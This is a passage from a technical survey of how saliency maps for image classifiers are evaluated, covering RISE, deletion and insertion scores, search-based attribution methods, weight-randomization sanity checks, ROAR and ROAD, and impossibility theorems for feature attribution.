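Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced the deletion and insertion scores, which grade a saliency map without needing people to mark where the object is. Each score is the area under a curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels changed. For deletion, a program blacks out pixels from most to least important according to the map, and a low area is good because it means the probability dropped sharply early on. For insertion, the program starts from a blurred copy of the photo and restores the pixels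 in the same order, and a high area is good.

In the first four-region example, deleting A, B, C and D in that order gives scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under the line through them is 0.20. Starting with B instead gives an area of 0.30. For insertion, the area is 0.70 when A comes first and 0.60 when B does. The order that RISE found therefore does better on both measures.

The second example shows why it helps to measure both insertion and deletion. Restoring A alone brings the score to 0.9, so insertion is 0.80 wherever the map ranks B. But deletion is 0.40 if B comes right after A and 0.80 if B comes last.

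The different starting points were a practical choice. A classifier is less likely to detect a false object, such as a "balloon" in an oval patch, on a blurred canvas than on a blank one. But blurring doesn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can usually infer the missing detail in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

The third measure, the pointing game, does use human labels. It is the share of maps whose brightest point lies inside a box around the object, averaged over the object categories. Nishankar and colleagues used a similar test to compare gradient methods.

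### RISE's results in 2018

Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on photos from ImageNet, with two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the older VGG16.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion (lower is better) | VGG16 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
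| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Occlusion | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE came first in every column, ahead even of Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals. In the pointing game on VOC, a collection of everyday photos, it scored 88.94% with ResNet-50, slightly below CAM's 90.60%. With VGG16, which lacks the final layers that CAM needs, RISE scored 87.33%, compared with 80.00% for the best method that uses the network's internals.

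RISE used 8,000 masks per photo for ResNet-50 and 4,000 for VGG16. Even with that many masks, some of the maps were noisy, especially when a photo contained objects of different sizes. In the paper's failure cases, the maps highlighted important features but also had bright patches scattered over the background.

Because RISE needs only a score, it also works on models that write captions. Such a model gives a probability for each possible next word, based on the photo and the words so far. Petsiuk and colleagues made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", using each word's probability as the score. The method also works on sentences the model didn't write, so they could make a map for "white" as the first word, even though that word isn't in the caption.

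RISE still serves as a control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* ran it with 4,000 masks alongside methods that use the network's internals. If such a method is no more faithful than RISE, using the internals has not improved faithfulness.

### Explanation by removing features

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods, including occlusion, LIME and RISE, in terms of three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to explain, and how to turn the results into one number per feature. The methods in this table all explain the model's prediction for a single input, so they differ only in how they remove features and how they turn the results into numbers.

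| Method | What replaces a hidden region | What determines a region's importance |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Black | Drop in the score when only that region is hidden |
| LIME (for images) | A default value, such as gray | Weight in the fitted linear model |
| RISE | Black | Average score when the region is visible |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other examples in the data | Shapley value |
| Meaningful perturbations | Blur | Membership in a small mask that lowers the score most |

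Covert and colleagues point out that RISE is close to an idea from the theory of cooperative games, the Banzhaf value. If every combination of regions is equally likely, the Banzhaf value of region $i$ is

$$\psi_i = \mathbb{E}[f \mid i \text{ visible}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid i \text{ hidden}]$$

RISE computes the first term and leaves out the second. In the first four-region example, the average score is 0.10 when A is hidden, 0.30 when B is hidden and 0.40 when C or D is hidden. Subtracting these averages from the RISE scores gives Banzhaf values of 0.60 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C and D, which RISE scored at 0.40. The ranking stays the same because, when each region is visible half the time, the Banzhaf value is twice the difference between the RISE score and the average over all masks. Subtracting the second term therefore wouldn't change the deletion and insertion results, which depend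 only on the ranking.

LIME produces the same numbers if it weights all combinations equally and does not penalize large coefficients. In the first example, it would fit $0.6 z_A + 0.2 z_B$, which predicts 0.8 when both regions are visible, while the true score is 0.9. The linear model cannot represent A and B affecting the score differently together than apart.

Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it accounts for such interactions and its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the full image and its output on the empty one. They criticize removing one feature at a time because this can give near-zero importance to a whole group of correlated features, such as the beak and neck in the second example.

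The choice of replacement also matters. Methods that paint removed pixels black miss the importance of pixels that are already black, as integrated gradients does with a black baseline. Covert and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, these methods gave no importance to the empty space at the top of a 4, even though that space distinguishes it from a 9.

Some researchers argue for averaging the output over all the ways the hidden part could plausibly have looked, given the visible part. No one knows the distribution of these possibilities for photographs, so in practice an image generator fills the gap, or a second network learns to predict the original model's output from incomplete images. Blurring is a compromise that takes less computation and is also common in work on game-playing agents, but large smooth shapes such as mountains remain visible after it.

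A single digital pathology slide can contain billions of pixels. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) note that RISE needs thousands of forward passes per slide, and that a black or plain-colored patch distorts the map because it doesn't look like real tissue. They still value masking methods because these work on vendors' closed models.

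### Searching for the best order of regions

The meaningful perturbations method optimizes a single mask instead of averaging over many. Sarpong and Commey describe it as lowering the class score as far as possible while penalizing large or ragged masks. A successor, extremal perturbations, fixes the mask's area in advance. Both methods use gradients to find the mask, so they need access to the network.

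Recent search methods need only the output. They divide the photo into $n$ regions, usually 50 to 100, and look for the order in which restoring the regions brings the score back fastest. If $U$ is the set of all regions and $G(X)$ is the class score when only the regions in $X$ are visible, a common objective is

$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

This is high if the chosen regions are enough for a high score and the remaining regions are not. In the second four-region example, once A is in the set, B adds nothing to $G(X)$. But moving B out of the remaining regions lowers their score from 0.9 to 0.1, so the search still puts B ahead of C and D.

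The standard search is greedy. It tries every region, keeps the best one, then tries each remaining region alongside it, and so on. With 64 regions, it tests 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets, and each set takes two forward passes, one for the chosen regions and one for the rest.

Researchers had justified greedy search by assuming diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less the more regions are already in the set. When that holds and adding a region never lowers the objective, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value. In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that the objective $F$ can't have diminishing returns, except in the trivial case where every region contributes a fixed amount.

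The reason is a symmetry in the formula. Adding a region to an empty set raises $F$ by as much as adding it after all the others. If this gain never increases as the set grows, it must therefore be constant. The usual guarantee for greedy search doesn't apply, though the search may still work well.

PhaseWin uses fewer forward passes. It scores all the remaining regions once and keeps the best. It then discards those that added almost nothing, rechecks only the strongest candidates, and leaves the rest for the next round. It has its own proven guarantee, which assumes, among other things, that a photo's evidence comes in a few blocks and that a second region from the same block adds little. The number of forward passes then grows roughly in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$.

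They tested the method on CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer trained on captioned images, and on ResNet-101, using 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photos for each. HSIC, in the table below, is a masking method that measures the statistical dependence between which parts of the image are visible and the model's output.

| Method | CLIP ViT-L/14 deletion | CLIP ViT-L/14 insertion | ResNet-101 deletion | ResNet-101 insertion | Forward passes per photo |
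|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.316 | 0.636 | 0.243 | 0.608 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.262 | 0.676 | 0.223 | 0.613 | 1,536 |
| Greedy search | 0.139 | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.793 | about 1,740 |
| PhaseWin | 0.163 | 0.799 | 0.156 | 0.767 | about 870 to 910 |

Eight years after its publication, RISE performs far worse than PhaseWin on the measures RISE introduced, and PhaseWin needs less than a fifth as many forward passes. However, RISE produces a map of pixels, which the experimenters had to convert into an order of regions for this comparison.

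Choosing one region at a time can still miss regions that matter only in combination. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TRACE. The method samples masks that each show exactly $k$ regions, keeps the highest-scoring ones, makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round, and repeats. Greedy search then starts from the best mask found. On CLIP ViT-L/14, this raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 with fewer forward passes than greedy search alone.

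Sometimes the mask itself is the goal. Gu, Wang and colleagues took questions that a vision-language model had answered wrongly because it hallucinated an object. Showing the model only the regions that TRACE had selected corrected 255 of 270 errors in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 in LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The repair is useful, but it is weaker as an explanation because TRACE searches for any view that produces the corrected answer, so its success doesn't establish what caused the wrong one.

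### Learning to rank

All these searches start from scratch for every photo. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) instead train a second network, AHA, to produce the map in one forward pass. AHA's training objective is the deletion score minus the insertion score.

Training needs gradients, and sorting has no useful ones, because a small change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or makes it jump. AHA therefore uses a soft version of sorting, in which a region can be, for example, 70% in first place and 30% in second. Adding up a region's shares of the first $k$ places gives a soft mask, which partly fades the region out. The deletion and insertion scores then change smoothly with the map, so backpropagation can improve the map.

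After training on ImageNet, AHA took 0.016 seconds per photo to explain a standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16), with an average deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611. MDA, which optimizes the same two measures separately for each photo, took 13.6 seconds and scored 0.156 and 0.611. With three extra training steps on the photo being explained, AHA improved to 0.122 and 0.649, in about half a second. However, a separate AHA must be trained for each classifier, using a representative set of images.

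AHA is neither a first-person nor a third-person explainer, because it is an extra model but learns from the classifier's responses rather than from reasons people supply. Schinagl and colleagues emphasize that its maps closely follow the outlines of objects. That makes the maps more plausible, but the sharp outlines could come from AHA itself, which has its own large pretrained vision network.

### Optimizing the test score

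If importance means the order in which removing regions makes the output collapse, then searching for that order is the direct approach. The deletion score then measures how well the search worked, so it isn't independent evidence that the map is faithful. Gu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that greedy search is closely aligned with the test. A good deletion score is more informative for Grad-CAM, which doesn't use masked photos, than for a method that searched for a good score. RISE falls in between, since it is built from masked photos but doesn't optimize the score.

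Methods also tend to improve exactly what they optimize. In the main experiments of Gu, Wang and colleagues, TRACE rated its masks only by the score of the visible regions, which insertion also measures. On ResNet-101, starting greedy search from these masks raised insertion from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened deletion from 0.130 to 0.142. On a CLIP version of the same network, insertion rose from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072.

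Covert and colleagues showed that which explanation scores higher can depend on how the test removes pixels. They compared two Shapley-value explanations of a digit classifier, one that replaced missing pixels with zeros and one that used a second network trained to handle incomplete images. They measured the classifier's error as the pixels each explanation marked as important were removed, so a higher score is better. The explanation based on zeros scored higher when the test also used zeros (10.3 to 4.4), and the one based on the second network scored higher when the test used that network (3.2 to 0.5).

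The same thing happens in a linear model, where one can work out the best possible map. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the plain gradient is optimal for both deletion and insertion if removing a pixel means adding noise to it. If removal means setting the pixel to zero, the best order also depends on the pixels' values. Deciding whether to trust these scores therefore partly means deciding which kind of removal they should use.

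A strong optimizer may also find weaknesses in the classifier instead of evidence in the photo. Schinagl and colleagues expected that an explainer trained on single pixels could learn fine patterns that mislead the classifier, so they rank whole cells of a grid during training, vary the grid's size and position, and penalize isolated bright points. Petsiuk and colleagues had used coarse masks in RISE partly for the same reason. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which explains bird classifiers through parts of the bird, makes the related criticism that pixel-level scores favor maps concentrated on the few most sensitive pixels over explanations that give one value to a whole wing.

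Measures outside the training objective better show how far AHA's advantage extends. One of them multiplies the photo by the map, which fades unimportant areas, and calculates how much confidence the classifier loses. With the three extra steps, AHA had the best deletion and insertion scores for ViT-B/16, but on this measure the classifier lost 12.5% of its confidence, compared with 11.2% for TIS, an older masking method. For a second vision transformer, with larger patches, AHA did better than TIS on this measure too, with a loss of 7.8% compared with 9.7%.

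## How can we tell whether a saliency map reflects the network?

Deletion and insertion scores test a saliency map by changing the photo. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead kept the photo the same and destroyed what the network had learned. If a saliency map hardly changes when that happens, it can't have been showing what the network learned. Their cautionary example was the edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its picture of a bird looks much like some saliency maps of the same bird.

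### Scrambling the weights or the labels

The weight test replaces the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the layer next to the logits and working back toward the image. It recomputes the saliency map after each layer, until no trained weights remain. A variant randomizes only one layer.

In the label test, researchers train another network of the same design on the same images with the labels shuffled, so a picture of a sandal may be labeled a coat. Adebayo and colleagues' network memorized its training set, matching more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that looks the same for both networks can't depend on how images relate to labels.

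The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same in the weight test, no matter how much of the network was randomized. In the label test, the guided backpropagation map changed but still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the class. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail these tests can't help anyone debug a network or find out what it learned.

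With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they ranked the pixels by signed score, the similarity disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### Why a failing map can still look good

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which for a black baseline is just its brightness. A made-up row of four pixels, the last two belonging to a white digit on black, shows what this does:

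| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Brightness × gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Brightness × gradient | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

The values for the two networks differ only in sign, so a heatmap of absolute values would highlight pixels 3 and 4 for both, and the digit would appear either way. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the map and makes maps look similar whatever the weights are.

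Edges can appear without any multiplication by the image. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 kernel $w$ over a gray image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $\ell$ is the network's output and $a$ is 1 wherever the ReLU lets a number through and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly colored area, the nine values of $a$ around a pixel are all 1 or all 0, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some are 1 and some are 0, so the gradient stands out. This happens even if the kernel is random. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may occur in deep networks. But a map of edges will outline the beak in any photo of a grebe, and a viewer who expects the beak to matter will take the outline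 for an explanation.

### Can the choice of task make a method fail?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted the logic of the weight test but objected to the images used in it. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network should respond mostly to the digit, and a random network may do so too. Both maps should then show the digit, and their similarity doesn't reveal a flaw in the attribution method. Many ImageNet photos also contain one centered object.

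In causal terms, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the testers use. Yona and Greenfeld therefore proposed comparing the maps across several tasks $t$ that could have included the same image $x$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,P(t \mid x)$$

$S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. For a digit, one task might be to name it and another to say whether its bottom half is missing. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for the random network and the network trained to name digits, but a clearly different map for the one trained to detect a missing bottom half.

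They also built tasks in which only part of the picture mattered. In one task, each picture contained two small photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The random network's maps covered both photos, but after training, the maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation covered only the espresso.

The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps don't depend on the network's weights. For an ordinary digit classifier, though, the map would still look the same without any training. Guided backpropagation also still produces nearly the same map for every class of a given network, as it did for the tiger cat and the boxer.

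### Noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started with two tests that disagreed. When they covered parts of an image with patches from a blurred copy, the rankings from guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP tracked the network's output better than those from the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The weight test gave the opposite order. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP and so had a stake in the outcome, but they traced the disagreement to two specific causes.

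One is the way the test measures similarity. A common choice is SSIM, which compares two maps patch by patch. It multiplies a term that compares the patches' averages by one that compares their patterns. The second term is

$$\frac{2c + \epsilon}{v_1 + v_2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $c$ is the covariance of the two patches, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their variances, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the two maps are independent random noise, the covariance and the score are both about zero. An attribution method that produced only noise would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the weights. Plain gradients are speckled, which may account for some of their success in the weight test.

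The other cause is that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues saw this when they kept the layers of VGG-16 up to the twelfth and randomized the rest. The LRP maps still highlighted a hat and the outline of a fish and still left the lake and the grass dark. Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, preserve even more. When they randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. The network had barely changed, so a faithful map should also stay nearly the same.

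Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smoothed version randomizes the layers from the bottom up and averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This made the plain gradient and SmoothGrad look worse but hardly affected guided backpropagation. The gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

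Their other version drops the similarity measure. It sorts each map's values into bins, computes the entropy $H$ of the resulting histogram (high if the values spread evenly over the bins), and reports the relative increase once every weight is random:

$$q = \frac{H_{\text{random}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}$$

This measure assumes that a faithful map should look more disordered when the network has learned nothing than when it has been trained. Guided backpropagation scored better on it than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. A map of pure noise did worse than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP still ranked below it.

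Entropy has weaknesses too. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes a very unstable SmoothGrad map that had a low entropy score because a few extreme pixels hid the noise everywhere else. Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistently each version of the test behaved under small and large disturbances. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original and both repairs scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The repairs were usually more reliable than the original, but often not significantly so.

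All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tried produced at least slightly different maps when the weights changed, so they all pass a test of whether the weights matter at all. Passing therefore rules out very little, and the size of the change can't be used to grade a method. Failing is more informative, as long as the testers know how the map should have changed. In 2026, for instance, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomized the final layers of their networks and found that CAM variants that use only activations, without gradients, gave nearly the same maps as before. Those layers turn activations into class scores, so such maps can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

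### Retraining without the important pixels

A map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Removing pixels can reveal this, but only if the network still works on the altered images. For this reason, Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in 2018, which trains a new network on images without their highest-ranked pixels. If those pixels were important, the new network's accuracy should fall sharply. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several attribution methods did little better than random rankings. The masking method in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) passed both ROAR and the weight test.

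ROAR shows which pixels a new network needs, though, and these may not be the pixels the original network used. Suppose the original recognizes grebes by the beak alone, although the neck would work just as well. A faithful map marks the beak, but when the tester removes the beak from every training photo, the new network learns to use the neck. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a poor grade. ROAR also can't grade a single map, only an attribution method as a whole.

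The replacement color can interfere as well. If the removed pixels all turn the same gray, they may form a gray silhouette of the bird, which the new network can learn to recognize. ROAD (Remove And Debias) instead fills each gap by blending it with its surroundings and adding a little noise, and it tests the original network without retraining. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, write the score as

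$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\big(p_{\text{least},k} - p_{\text{most},k}\big)$$

where $p_{\text{least},k}$ is the class probability after removing the fraction $k$ of pixels that the map ranks lowest, and $p_{\text{most},k}$ is the probability after removing the same fraction from the top. They used fractions of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the grebe probability is 0.9 without the least important fifth of the pixels and 0.5 without the most important fifth, that step contributes 0.4. Blended patches look more natural than gray ones, but no one can guarantee that the network treats them as it would a real photo.

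### Do the scores agree with each other?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked the scores with statistics psychologists use to judge whether a test is reliable. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes, and compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's average color or random colors.

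Which method did best depended on the color used to paint over the pixels. Gradient times input did best with the average color, and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best with random colors. Removing the least important pixels first nearly reversed the ranking, when it should have produced a similar one, and put the edge detector among the best. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even color, which a tester can paint over without losing much. Painting over an edge in the average color changes its contrast but leaves it visible.

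The ranking also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. A method's higher average score over a dataset is therefore weak evidence that its map of any one photo is better than another method's. The experiment used only one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that others should repeat on their own models.

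In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues built images in which they knew which pixels could identify the class. Each image shows one of six geometric shapes, such as a filled circle or an empty triangle, on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class uses the same backgrounds, so the background can't help identify the shape. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shape's pixels, although a network could still rely on one corner of a triangle and ignore the rest.

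The experimenters applied ten attribution methods to four networks and checked how well each score tracked the maps' similarity to the true shape. Average drop, the confidence lost after multiplying the photo by the map, did worst. TIS beat AHA on this measure, but its small lead is weak evidence because a map that leaves the whole photo visible gets a perfect score.

Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map that gives every pixel a score of 0.5, apart from one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Masking a photo with this map only darkens it, yet the map's average drop was comparable to that of real methods. It scored low on ROAD. On the shapes, the best metric was ARCC, which the researchers had designed themselves. ARCC combines ROAD with a reward for compact maps and a check that the method produces a similar map when it explains the photo masked by the first map. On synthetic birds, ARCC and ROAD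 performed about equally well. The reward for compactness suits small shapes, but it would penalize a faithful map of a network that uses most of the image.

### What happens on real images and current networks

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, from September 2026, shows how much the replacement matters. The network classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The researchers removed patches in four ways. One used a "black" value and another a "white" value, both far outside the range of the scans. A third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, needs no replacement value because it excludes the patch from the transformer's attention calculations. The table gives deletion scores, for which lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is a version of rollout that uses gradients to make the map specific to a class.

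| How the patches were ranked | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random ranking does about as well as any method, probably because the patches disrupt the network wherever they fall. With attention masking, the same maps' results differ clearly from those of a random ranking. The researchers also emphasize that Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap ranks between columns, but the differences between their scores are smaller than the uncertainty. The evidence is clearer that HiResCAM, which its designers intended as a more faithful Grad-CAM, does worse than Grad-CAM with every replacement.

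Grad-CAM leads partly because the deletion score tracks the probability of one class and Grad-CAM makes its map for that class, while attention rollout's map doesn't depend on the class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind attention rollout's 0.413. The study covers one network, which was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

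The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues suggests that a ranking of saliency methods on one network won't hold on another. They ranked the methods on each of eight networks by how often the brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between the convolutional network and the larger transformer with linear attention, it was 0.17. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that also uses second and third derivatives, hit the box on 97% of the photos with the convolutional network but on 49% with the original vision transformer, which is worse than choosing a pixel at random.

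These rankings measure how well the maps locate objects, not how faithful they are. Nishankar and colleagues also computed a faithfulness correlation by replacing random sets of pixels and correlating the sum of each set's scores with the drop in the network's output. The averages all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while results for single images typically varied by more than 0.2, so the measure couldn't distinguish the methods. This may be partly because each set contained only 224 pixels, about 0.4% of the photo, and because the researchers had converted all the maps to absolute values, so evidence against a class counted the same as evidence for it. Another faithfulness measure was positive for Grad-CAM on the convolutional network (0.23) and negative on a transformer called MaxViT (−0.09). The benchmark therefore shows that success at locating objects doesn't carry over from one network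 design to another, but it doesn't show which methods are most faithful on transformers.

In a November 2026 comparison of 15 methods, Kavak and Wachinger had each method explain the same photo twice, once for the correct class and once for a randomly chosen class, and measured how similar the two maps were. A score of 1 means that the map didn't change. The table lists six of the methods. The methods in the top three rows wouldn't run on the transformer in the study, so their scores come from ResNet-50 alone and are only roughly comparable with those in the other rows.

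| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation | Brightest pixel on the object | Similarity after changing the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.00 | 78% | 1.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.98 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.218 | 0.214 | 0.00 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Plain gradient (absolute values) | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.01 | 67% | 0.56 |
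| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.02 | 71% | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.21 | 85% | 0.40 |

Guided backpropagation has a better deletion score than the plain gradient, much as Binder and colleagues had found, but a far worse insertion score. Removing outlines may make a photo harder for almost any classifier to recognize, but restoring only the outlines doesn't give this classifier enough information to classify it. The column on changing the class shows the problem more directly, because a map that hardly changes with the class can't explain why the network chose that class, however well it scores on deletion.

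Kavak and Wachinger's own method, in the last row, does well in every column, including those that don't involve removing pixels. This is stronger evidence than a good deletion score from a method that optimizes deletion. Kavak and Wachinger criticize DiffIG, which steers its maps with a reward trained on the same insertion and deletion test used to grade it. But DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score with the steering switched off, so most of its success must come from something else, probably averaging over many paths.

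### Why agreement with human-drawn boxes is not enough

Guided Grad-CAM put its brightest pixel on the object more often than any of the other 14 methods in that comparison, although its maps changed little with the class and its faithfulness correlation was zero. A method can easily locate the object without any information about the network's reasons, because photographers tend to center their subjects and the subject often has the sharpest outlines.

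In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM hit the box in every photo for three of the eight networks, but only 51% to 60% of its maps' total score fell within the object's exact outline. By that stricter measure, VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the photo, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

Even an exact outline has the same weakness as the box around the car on the road, because the network may rely on something outside it. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a set of X-rays in which every image of a tumor also has a small cross at the bottom, so a network learns to look for the cross. A faithful map would highlight the cross and score zero against a doctor's outline of the tumor, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the tumor would score perfectly.

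We can judge a saliency map by the region it highlights when experimenters have arranged the training so that only one region can predict the label, as with the shapes on the *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds or the espresso next to the baboon. In the espresso example, a map that highlights the baboon is wrong, but one that highlights the espresso may still be wrong about which part of it the network used.

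## Are there things no saliency map can tell us?

The tests so far compare attribution methods with one another, so they can't show whether there are limits that a better method wouldn't overcome. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method in a large family can answer every question about a network. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which researchers often choose for their provable properties.

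### One attribution, opposite behavior

Integrated gradients is complete, so for a network with a single input $x$ and a baseline of 0, its attribution must equal the output at $x$ minus the output at 0. The table compares three functions at $x = 1$.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
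| $h(x) = \max(x, 1 - x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |

The first two functions have the same attribution, but raising $x$ a little further increases $f$ and decreases $g$. The third equals $f$ for every $x$ above 0.5, yet its attribution is 0. So raising an input with a positive attribution can lower the output, and the output can depend on an input whose attribution is zero.

All three attributions correctly describe how the output changes when the input goes all the way from the baseline to its current value. But people usually want to know about other changes, such as whether a network that reads X-rays would respond if a watermark in the corner looked slightly different.

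### Why the map can't beat a coin toss

Bilodeau and colleagues treat such a question as a hypothesis test. Suppose someone wants to know whether slightly brightening one pixel raises or lowers the grebe score. They see the saliency map $\phi$ but not the network, so they answer "lowers" with a probability $q(\phi)$ that depends only on the map. Specificity is the chance that they answer "raises" when that is correct, and sensitivity is the chance that they answer "lowers" when that is correct. Each is measured on the network where the person's rule does worst.

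A coin toss scores 0.5 on both specificity and sensitivity, while always answering "lowers" scores 0 on specificity and 1 on sensitivity. The two scores add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the map, and by the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution method can get a higher total. "Linear" here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

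The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the pixel must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside that range. A black baseline meets this condition unless the pixel is nearly black. Second, the possible networks must include some that behave as the question supposes near the photo and whose output follows straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this. The theorem needs no assumptions about the data or the training, so doing better than a coin toss requires some further knowledge of the network.

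The proof generalizes the trick in the table. Start with a network whose score rises as the pixel brightens, and leave it unchanged near the photo. Farther away, tilt the function until its output at the baseline makes the attribution come out at 0. Do the same for a network whose score falls. If both networks ignore all the other pixels, completeness and linearity force their maps to be identical. The person then gives the same answer with the same probability in both cases, so
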